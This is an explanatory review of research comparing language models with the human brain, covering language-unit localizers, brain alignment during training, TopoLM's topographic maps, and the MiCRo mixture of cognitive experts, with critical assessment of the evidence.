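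The selected units also behaved somewhat like the brain's language network. They responded most to normal sentences, less to scrambled words or to grammatical sentences with made-up words, and least to scrambled non-words. They also responded weakly to arithmetic and computer code. These results are good evidence that the localizer finds something more general than a reaction to its own 480 test items.

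The link with brain recordings was weaker. Very small sets of language units predicted brain activity better than random sets of the same size, but the difference was not significant when the sets contained 0.5% or more of a model's units. The information that predicts brain activity is evidently spread well beyond the units that matter most for grammar.

### Mixed results for reasoning and social understanding

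The brain has other specialised networks. One, called the multiple demand network, becomes more active as a task gets harder, and another helps people think about what others believe. AlKhamissi and colleagues used two more localizers to look for counterparts in language models. For reasoning, they compared the models' responses to 100 hard sums and 100 easy ones. For social understanding, they compared responses to ten stories about a person with a false belief and ten about an outdated photograph or other record.

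The team found specialised reasoning units in only three of the ten models and social units in four. Phi-3.5-mini's score on mathematics problems fell from 40.3% to 32.1% when the team removed its reasoning units, but not when they removed random units. Qwen2.5-3B's score fell by about nine points in both cases. On questions about false beliefs, Qwen2.5-3B got 77.1% right without its supposed social units but only 46.9% without random ones, whereas removing the social units should have done more harm if the localizer had identified them correctly.

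*Evaluating Contrast Localizer for Identifying Causal Units in Social & Mathematical Tasks* (Jamaa, AlKhamissi and colleagues, 2025) tested these two localizers more thoroughly, with three tests for each ability, on 11 language models and five models that also process images. The models had 3 to 90 billion parameters. The study also added a tougher comparison by switching off the units that were least active during the task.

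Removing the top-ranked units did no more damage than removing the controls. On one mathematics test, removing the least active units did significantly more damage. Removing the units from the mathematics localizer affected social reasoning more than removing those from the social localizer did. Together with the earlier mixed results, these findings seriously weaken the case for using these localizers to find reasoning or social units.

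The work by Jamaa and colleagues weakens the language results much less, because they did not retest the language localizer. That localizer uses far more examples than the social one, and removing the units it selected had large effects in all ten models. But the language study compared this only with removing random units. Also removing the least active units as a control would strengthen its evidence.

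A different method has since produced much clearer divisions. Han, Andreas and colleagues (2026), in *Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models*, a study from August 2026 in which AlKhamissi was not involved, examined six models on 46 tasks in language, formal reasoning, social reasoning and physical reasoning. They used pairs of nearly identical problems with different answers, such as 86 + 15 and 86 + 16. For each neuron, they estimated its importance as

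Δ*a* × ∂*L*/∂*a*,

where Δ*a* is the difference in its activity between the two problems and *L* is the gap between the model's scores for the two answers. A neuron thus ranks highly only if its activity changes and the change affects the answer. A contrast localizer checks only the activity.

The team then disrupted the 0.1% of neurons that mattered most for one task and tested the model on another. Accuracy fell by 25.9% on average when both tasks were in the same domain and by 2.5% when they were not. Within a domain, the drop was largest for formal reasoning (32.0%) and smallest for social reasoning (7.9%).

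This suggests that AlKhamissi's mixed results came partly from the localizers and not from a lack of specialisation. Model size may also have mattered, since Han and colleagues used models with 24 to 123 billion parameters, while those in *The LLM Language Network* had at most 13 billion. But Jamaa and colleagues included models of up to 90 billion and still found no clear effect, so the method probably mattered more.

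People with damage confined to the language network often lose much of their language but can still calculate and reason. AlKhamissi and colleagues wrote that models differed in this respect, because a model without its language units could not understand any task given in words. In Han and colleagues' newer study, however, models with disrupted language neurons made grammatical errors but largely kept their ability to reason. The results may differ because the two teams chose their targets differently and Han and colleagues disrupted a smaller share of the model.

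In an EPFL article, AlKhamissi suggested another way to separate language from other abilities, using a model that also accepts images. Researchers could remove the model's language units and see whether it could no longer read text in a picture but could still identify objects.

### When brain alignment appears in training

*From Language to Cognition* tracks how brain alignment changes as a model is trained. The team used Pythia, a family of open models whose developers had saved copies during training. They tested eight sizes, from 14 million to 6.9 billion parameters, at 34 points spanning about 300 billion tokens (words or parts of words). They predicted brain activity from only the 128 most language-selective units of each model, so that larger models would not have an advantage from having more units.

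Alignment barely changed for the first 128 million tokens. It then rose steeply and peaked at around 8 billion tokens, less than 3% of the way through training, before levelling off or declining. The pattern was much the same in models of very different sizes.

In strict tests on held-out topics, untrained models, whose parameters are still random, reached about half the brain alignment of trained ones. The most important factor was whether a network combined information from several words. Networks that used only the last token scored lower, and the best untrained design had both attention and a way to represent word order.

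To find out what the rise in alignment corresponds to, the team used a distinction from *Dissociating language and thought in large language models* (2023). Formal competence is knowledge of a language's rules and patterns, and functional competence is the ability to use language in the world, which also requires knowledge and reasoning. The team measured formal competence with BLiMP and SyntaxGym, and functional competence with six tests of science knowledge and of social, physical and commonsense reasoning. Brain alignment followed formal competence significantly more closely than functional competence, which kept improving long after alignment had levelled off.

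This fits the view that the language network deals mainly with language itself. But AlKhamissi and colleagues go further than their data when they write that formal competence "actively drives" alignment. Two curves that both rise early and then flatten will match well even if neither causes the other. Alignment also began to rise before the grammar scores did. The team suggested that tests scored as right or wrong may miss gradual progress, which is possible but doesn't establish what causes alignment to rise.

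The results also conflict with the instruction-tuning study, in which Aw and colleagues found that alignment correlated strongly with model size (*r* = 0.95) and world knowledge (*r* = 0.81). They compared finished models, using all the units in each model's best layer. Larger models usually know more and have more units per layer, so those correlations cannot separate the effects of knowledge, size and number of units. The later study is the better guide to what matters for the language network because it followed the same models over time and controlled for the number of units. With the number of units fixed, size no longer reliably predicted alignment.

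Later in training, the models also became less like human readers. Up to about 2 billion tokens, models that predicted the next word better also predicted brain activity and reading times better. These correlations then faded, and in the larger models, brain alignment and the match with reading times moved in opposite directions. AlKhamissi and colleagues suggest that models start to diverge from people once they predict words better than people can.

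### Creative thinking

Most studies of brain alignment use recordings of people who are only reading or listening. *Large Language Models Align with the Human Brain during Creative Thinking* (Ismayilzada, Luchini and colleagues, 2026) used fMRI recordings of 170 people thinking of original uses for everyday objects. In a control task, they thought of an object's typical properties. AlKhamissi was the fourth of eight authors.

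Each person saw only about 23 objects per task, too few to fit a useful regression, so the team compared patterns of similarity. For every pair of objects (253 pairs for 23 objects), they measured how different the brain's two responses were and how different the model's were. They then checked whether the pairs that differed most in the brain also differed most in the model.

In the default mode network, a set of regions involved in creative thought, alignment was higher for larger models (*r* = 0.55) and for models that produced more original ideas (*r* = 0.52). Neither relationship was significant in the control task or in a network that mainly handles movement and touch. Both relationships were weaker when the team measured the models' activity after the response instead of right after the prompt.

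The link with size is consistent with *From Language to Cognition*, which looked at a different brain network. But the evidence is fairly fragile. The correlation with size appeared when the team used the activity for the last token, and the correlation with originality appeared when they averaged over all tokens. Each was weaker with the other method. Overall alignment was also mostly similar in the creative and control tasks, so only its relationship with size and originality seems specific to creativity. AlKhamissi and colleagues had also found in 2025 that similarity patterns were worse than regression at telling real sentences from random text, though on different data.

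The team also compared versions of the same model with different fine-tuning. A version tuned for creativity was aligned with brain activity during people's more creative answers but not during their less creative ones. A version trained on step-by-step reasoning was negatively aligned with brain activity during the more creative answers. Training for problems with one right answer may therefore move models away from human creative thinking, but so far the evidence comes from only a handful of models.

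### Does predicting the brain show a shared mechanism?

The main objection to this line of research is that a model can predict brain activity without working like a brain. A mercury thermometer predicts the reading of an electronic one almost perfectly because both respond to the same temperature, but they work differently. A model and a brain likewise respond to the same sentences, and regression needs only some shared information to link the two. The scores of untrained models strengthen this objection, since those models have learned nothing about language.

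*Dissociating language and thought in large language models* says that successful prediction indicates some correspondence with the language network, but does not claim a one-to-one match. In *Scaling and context steer LLMs along the same computational path*, Raugel, Rapin and colleagues (2025) wrote that it was still unclear whether alignment comes from a similar sequence of computations.

The ablations answer part of the objection. They show that a model needs its language units to handle language, rather than those units merely being active when a sentence appears. This parallels the loss of language in some people after a stroke. But the ablations do not show what the units compute, and two systems can both depend on specialised parts while using them differently. AlKhamissi and colleagues say only that their results "may suggest" shared computations.

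Stronger evidence would require comparing the steps that lead to a response in models and brains. Raugel and colleagues tried this with 17 models and recordings of brain activity over time as people listened to ten hours of an audiobook. They concluded that a model's sequence of processing is closer to the brain's when the model is larger and has a longer context. This similarity is harder to explain by shared information alone, though two systems could still go through similar stages in the same order and use different computations at each one.

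## Building brain-like language models and the current research focus

To test why a language model resembles the brain, researchers can build a suspected cause into a model and see whether the resemblance appears. Comparing a finished model with the brain can't easily show the cause. AlKhamissi has worked on several models of this kind at EPFL, from a small untrained network to a language model with separate parts for different kinds of thinking.

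### A network that has learned nothing

In 2021, Schrimpf and colleagues found that language models with random parameters predicted activity in the brain's language network fairly well. In *Brain-Like Language Processing via a Shallow Untrained Multihead Attention Network* (2024), AlKhamissi, Tuckute and colleagues investigated which parts of the architecture were responsible. The team used a localizer to select language units and measured the network's brain alignment as they built it up piece by piece. In *New preprint* (2024), the EPFL lab credits AlKhamissi, the first author, with finding the answer.

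The two most important components were tokenization and aggregation. Tokenization cuts text into tokens, commonly by keeping frequent words whole and splitting rare ones into pieces. Aggregation combines information from several tokens. The network does this with multihead attention, a set of attention modules working side by side. When their parameters are random, the weight each word gets is arbitrary, but the output still depends on all the words so far. Sentences that share many words therefore tend to get similar vectors. Recurrence, which here means passing the output through the same layer again, improved alignment further.

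The lab reported that the resulting network's alignment with brain and behavioural data was state of the art. When the team used the untrained network as the first stage of a language model, the model learned more efficiently than comparable designs.

The result now looks weaker than it did in 2024 because untrained networks fell far behind trained ones in the stricter tests of *From Language to Cognition*. But that later study supported the finding about aggregation.

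AlKhamissi also led *Dreaming Out Loud* (2024), which was inspired by child development. It trained a model on a small amount of text, then on captions the model had written for new images.

### Giving each unit a place

Neighbouring neurons in the brain often respond to similar things, so scans show patches that prefer verbs and others that prefer nouns. The units of an ordinary language model have no location, but *TopoLM* (Rathi, Mehrer and colleagues, 2024) assigns them one. Neil Rathi of Stanford, who had a summer fellowship at EPFL, and Johannes Mehrer were equal lead authors, and AlKhamissi was the third author. The paper appeared at the International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR) in 2025.

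TopoLM has 12 layers, each with two sets of 784 units. The team arranged every set in random order on a grid of 28 by 28. It then trained the model to minimise

*ℓ* = TL + Σₖ *α*ₖ SLₖ, with SLₖ = ½(1 − corr(**r**ₖ, **d**ₖ)).

TL is the usual penalty for predicting the next token badly. For every pair of units in set *k*, **r**ₖ contains the correlation between their activities and **d**ₖ contains 1 divided by the distance between them. The spatial term SLₖ is close to 0 if neighbours respond alike and distant units do not, 0.5 if distance makes no difference, and 1 if the pattern is reversed.

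The weight *α* was 2.5 for every set. Lower values didn't produce a clear map, and higher ones made the model worse at language. To save computing time, the team calculated the spatial term on five small, randomly chosen neighbourhoods at a time. A control model had the same design but an *α* of 0. Neither model was trained on brain data.

The spatial term rewards similar neighbours, so some clustering is expected, and what the clusters respond to is more interesting than their existence. When the team gave TopoLM both sentences and non-words, several separate patches of language units appeared, most with similar responses. Verbs and nouns also activated different patches. The team measured this clustering with Moran's *I*, which is about 0 for a random arrangement and 1 for perfect clustering. The brain data scored 0.96, TopoLM 0.48 and the control 0.11. An fMRI scan blurs nearby neurons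 together, and imitating that blur raised the scores to 0.81 for TopoLM and 0.60 for the control. These scores are a fairer comparison with the brain, and they show a smaller advantage for TopoLM over the control.

The best evidence comes from comparing concrete and abstract words. An earlier fMRI study had found that responses to verbs and nouns differed for concrete words but not for abstract ones. TopoLM showed the same pattern, with Moran's *I* of 0.80 for concrete words and 0.23 for abstract ones, compared with 0.11 and 0.12 in the control. The spatial term doesn't refer to concreteness, so the model must have learned this difference from text.

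One mismatch remained. The brain's language network responds more to sentences than to lists of unconnected words, but neither TopoLM nor the control did.

The spatial term had these effects on performance:

| Test | TopoLM | Control |
|---|---|---|
| BLiMP (grammar) | 0.71 | 0.76 |
| GLUE (broader understanding) | 0.68 | 0.65 |
| Brain-Score (brain alignment) | 0.78 | 0.80 |

Rathi and colleagues write that the map comes at "virtually no cost", which is somewhat generous. On BLiMP, TopoLM's lead over chance was about a fifth smaller than the control's. Its next-token loss was also higher, at 3.075 compared with 2.966. This corresponds to an increase from 19.4 to 21.6 in perplexity, the number of equally likely tokens that would leave a model just as uncertain. The map also did not improve brain alignment. TopoLM is therefore more useful for explaining how the brain's layout might arise than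 for improving language models. Even as an explanation it is limited, because each layer has its own map, while the cortex is a continuous sheet.

### Four experts in every layer

*Mixture of Cognitive Reasoners* (MiCRo) uses a division of labour that the researchers chose in advance, whereas TopoLM's clusters form by themselves. AlKhamissi, De Sabbata and colleagues released the work in June 2025, revised it that October and published it at ICLR in 2026. AlKhamissi is the first author, and EPFL describes him as the doctoral student leading the research.

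MiCRo starts from an ordinary pretrained model. The team made four copies of each layer, called experts, and added a small network called a router. At every layer, the router scores the four experts for each token and sends the token to the one with the highest score. The model therefore stores about four times as many parameters in its layers, but uses roughly as many per token as before. Each expert has a counterpart in the brain:

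| Expert | Brain network | Material used to shape it |
|---|---|---|
| Language | Language network | No datasets of its own, only phrases from the other three groups |
| Logic | Multiple demand network | Mathematics, formal logic, physics |
| Social | Theory of mind network | Irony, indirect speech, emotions, other people's beliefs |
| World | Default mode network | Biology, chemistry, everyday physical knowledge, cause and effect |

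The last pairing is the loosest. The default mode network is active when people rest, remember, imagine things or follow long stories, which is rather different from knowing facts about chemistry.

Training has three stages:

1. The team collected 3,055 examples from 19 existing datasets. OpenAI's o1 model wrote step-by-step answers where there were none, and GPT-4o labeled each phrase with one of the four experts. Each expert then learned to predict the tokens in its own phrases.
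2. The team froze the experts and trained only the routers on the same examples. The routers did not see the labels. They learned which expert to use from how well the model predicted the next token.
3. The team trained the whole model on 939,000 general examples of following instructions. Nothing in this stage required the experts to stay specialised.

The specialisation remained almost unchanged after the third stage, although there were only about 0.3% as many labeled examples as general ones. Copying whole layers seems to have been important. Most mixture-of-experts models copy only part of each layer and share the attention module. When the team tried this, a model with 1 billion parameters specialised as intended, but one with 3 billion did not.

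### One prompt through the model

EPFL gives the example of Emma, who wants to split a dinner bill of 60 Swiss francs among three friends. She knows that Jake has just lost his job and is too proud to admit he is short of money.

The model cuts this text into tokens, and in the early layers the routers send most of them to the language expert. In deeper layers, tokens such as "60" and "three" tend to go to the logic expert, and the words about Jake's pride to the social expert. The training did not specify this order, because the labels were the same for every layer.

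The expert that handles a token can still use attention to draw on all the earlier tokens, including those that other experts processed. The social expert can therefore use the size of the bill when it processes "proud". The model writes its answer in the same way, one token at a time. The logic expert would do most of the processing for "20 francs each", and the social expert would do most of it for a suggestion that Emma quietly pay Jake's share.

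The model's answer can be wrong even when it routes a prompt well. The 1-billion-parameter version solves only about a third of the school-level word problems in GSM8K, a common mathematics test. A public demonstration, *Mixture of Cognitive Reasoner (MiCRo) Expert Routing Visualizer*, displays the routing for any prompt and lets users switch experts off.

AlKhamissi and colleagues checked the routing against human judgement using 1,000 six-word sentences that people had rated for earlier research. The more a sentence was about someone's mental state, the more the router used the social expert (*r* = 0.7). The ratings did not cover anything related to logic, so they could not be used to test the logic expert.

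### Switching experts off

Removing the logic expert greatly lowered scores on two mathematics tests, while removing the social expert slightly raised them. On broader tests, some groups of questions depended mainly on one expert and others on several. Removing the language expert substantially lowered performance on nearly everything.

Users can also steer the model by keeping only the language expert and one other. Answers become more empathetic with the social expert and more analytical without it. AlKhamissi points out that users can prompt an ordinary model for a more social answer, whereas MiCRo lets them change the model itself. The evidence for steering consists of sample answers, which don't show how reliable the method is or whether it works better than prompting.

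MiCRo is also useful for testing localizers, because its builders know where each ability should be. The mathematics localizer correctly picked out the logic expert. The language localizer picked out the language expert in early layers but the world expert in later ones. The social localizer was less successful, though it did better in the larger model. These results are consistent with the earlier doubts about the social localizer but are more encouraging for the mathematics one.

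### Results against matched baselines

The team compared MiCRo with two models trained on the same data. One was an ordinary model without experts. The other had four experts per layer but no stage that assigned them different roles. The tests were GSM8K, the harder Minerva Math, academic questions (MMLU) and varied reasoning puzzles (BBH). These are the results for the two Llama models, with an average added:

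| Model | GSM8K | Minerva | MMLU | BBH | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1B, ordinary | 36.8% | 4.8% | 29.7% | 30.4% | 25.4% |
| 1B, unspecialised experts | 30.5% | 3.7% | 27.1% | 27.4% | 22.2% |
| 1B, MiCRo | 34.7% | 4.6% | 31.2% | 29.8% | 25.1% |
| 3B, ordinary | 58.0% | 14.4% | 48.6% | 44.1% | 41.3% |
| 3B, unspecialised experts | 51.6% | 12.3% | 45.2% | 42.2% | 37.8% |
| 3B, MiCRo | 57.2% | 13.0% | 45.4% | 42.0% | 39.4% |

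AlKhamissi and colleagues say that MiCRo "outperforms or matches comparable baselines". This is fair when MiCRo is compared with unspecialised experts in these two sizes, although the unspecialised version was slightly ahead in a smaller model with 360 million parameters. But it is too favourable when MiCRo is compared with the ordinary models, which had higher averages in both sizes while storing far fewer parameters. The 3.2-point gap on MMLU in the larger size is also well beyond the margin of error.

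Switching off the least useful expert raised MiCRo's scores further. For MMLU and BBH, however, the team tried the different options on each group of questions and reported the best result. A user who had to choose in advance which expert to switch off would probably gain less. Being able to see and control what MiCRo does is therefore a stronger argument for it than its accuracy.

The team also tested whether MiCRo behaves more like people, using ten measures from seven psychology experiments in a benchmark called CogBench. They include risk taking and how people explore unfamiliar options. On each measure, random behaviour scores 0 and average human behaviour scores 1. The overall similarity is

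*S* = 1 − (1/*n*) Σ |*s*ᵢ − 1| / max(1, *s*ᵢ),

where *s*ᵢ is the score on measure *i* and *n* is the number of measures. A model that scores 0.5 on a measure and one that scores 2 both get a penalty of 0.5, so overshooting human behaviour counts against a model too.

Both Llama versions of MiCRo were more similar to humans on average than their baselines were, while the smallest models were about equal to theirs. It is unclear from the experiment why dividing a model into these four experts would make its risk taking more human.

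### Does modularity appear without special training?

Many large models already use a mixture of experts to save computing time. *How Modular Is a Frontier Mixture-of-Experts?* (Salomone, Gandhi and Asaria, 2026) tested whether the experts in one such model, Command A+, had specialised by themselves. The model has 218 billion parameters and 128 experts per layer, and its router chooses eight of them for each token. The researchers selected groups of 16 experts that seemed to specialise in mathematics, code, general knowledge, Arabic, Chinese or Spanish, and registered these guesses before switching any experts off.

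A group of experts counted as a module if removing it did more damage than removing random experts and harmed every other ability at most a third as much as its own. Only the Arabic group passed under the strictest statistical rule. Removing it raised the model's perplexity on Arabic text from 8.2 to 49 and affected other languages much less. The mathematics group looked specialised when the researchers measured the probability the model assigned to correct solutions, but when they counted correct answers instead, removing the group also hurt general reasoning.

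Salomone and colleagues' findings do not contradict MiCRo's main result. They were looking for modularity that arises without deliberate training, and they cite MiCRo as an example of modularity that researchers trained into a model. If anything, their findings make MiCRo's first two training stages look more necessary.

They raise questions about how AlKhamissi's team measured modularity. The ablation tests in MiCRo mostly count correct answers, and they set no limit in advance on acceptable damage to other abilities. The logic expert's large effect on mathematics would probably survive stricter testing. The language expert would probably fail the one-third rule, since removing it harms almost every ability. This also makes it different from the human language network, which people can lose and still be able to reason.

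The result for Command A+ seems to conflict with that of Han and colleagues, who found clear divisions between kinds of reasoning in ordinary models. Both results can be right if specialised neurons are scattered across many experts, because Han and colleagues selected individual neurons by their effect on the answer, while Salomone and colleagues removed whole experts selected by routing.

Models can also develop modular experts without labeled examples. The Decoder's *Researchers train AI model that hits near full performance* describes EMO, a model from the Allen Institute for AI and UC Berkeley that develops modules during pretraining. EMO can work almost as well with only 12.5% of its experts as with all of them.

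### Do specialised models match specialised brain regions?

AlKhamissi and colleagues did not test whether MiCRo's experts predict activity in the brain networks they are modelled on. They explained that few fMRI datasets engage the non-language networks in a way that allows this test.

Sourati, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Cognitive Expert Language Models Better Align with the Corresponding Brain Systems*, tested a similar idea with other models. They made six versions of each of three language models, specialised for sensory, spatial, numerical, logical, social and abstract thinking, once by fine-tuning and once with only a prompt. For each brain region, they ranked the six versions by how well each predicted activity there relative to the rest of the brain. If specialisation made no difference, the version matching the region would rank 3.5 on average.

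The matching versions ranked better than that in all 18 combinations of model, method and dataset, and the difference was significant in 12. In the clearest case, their average rank was about 1.9. Control versions with irrelevant expertise, such as the anatomy of zebra stripes, helped rule out the possibility that any change to the prompt would have the same effect.

This supports the premise behind MiCRo, that a model specialised in one kind of thinking can become more like the brain system for it. But the study did not include MiCRo, so MiCRo's own experts remain untested. The results also weaken one possible argument for its architecture, since a prompt was enough to move an ordinary model towards the matching brain regions and separate modules are evidently not necessary for that effect. Sourati and colleagues' experts were versions of an entire model, so they provide no evidence about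 MiCRo's router or its benchmark scores.

### From the average brain to individuals

AlKhamissi describes his doctoral work as a "virtuous circle" in which neuroscience helps improve language models, which then help explain the brain. He is also first author of *Discovering Functionally Selective Brain Regions with a Deep Topographic Multimodal Model*, which extends TopoLM's mapping approach beyond text. According to the EPFL AI Center, he now aims to adapt language models to predict the brain activity and behaviour of people or populations new to the models, especially in connection with cognitive disorders.

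The 2025 paper *Inducing Dyslexia in Vision Language Models* is a step in this direction. Melika Honarmand, another doctoral student working with Schrimpf, led the study, and AlKhamissi was a co-author. In models that process both images and text, the team used a localizer to find units that respond selectively to written words, similar to a brain region that is often less active in people with dyslexia. Switching off these units made the models worse at reading but left their general understanding of images and language largely intact. Switching off random units did not have this effect. The damaged models had trouble with the sounds of words, as many people with dyslexia do, but not significantly more trouble with spelling patterns.

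The analogy has an important limit because dyslexia develops as a child learns to read, whereas the team damaged models that could already read. That is closer to losing the ability after a brain injury. Disrupting the same units from the start of training would better test how dyslexia arises.

*MIRAGE* (Gokce, AlKhamissi and Schrimpf, 2026) addresses the other half of the aim, predicting brain activity. It predicts fMRI responses across the whole brain while someone watches a video with sound and speech. It uses features from Qwen3-Omni, a model that processes images, audio and text together. It learns how much to use from each of the model's 48 layers, an approach AlKhamissi also used in his 2021 system for Arabic dialects. In controlled comparisons, features from a model trained on all these inputs together predicted brain activity better than features from separate models for each input.

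MIRAGE can so far predict responses only for the four people whose recordings the team used to train it, because its last stage has separate parameters for each person. It should also work best on videos similar to the television series *Friends*. At Meta, d’Ascoli, Rapin and colleagues (2026) trained TRIBE v2 on more than 1,000 hours of recordings from 720 people, and it can also predict the responses of people outside that group.

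Predicting the responses of people with a cognitive disorder may be even harder. A model trained mostly on other people could learn to ignore the differences that matter, so it would probably also need recordings from many people with the disorder.
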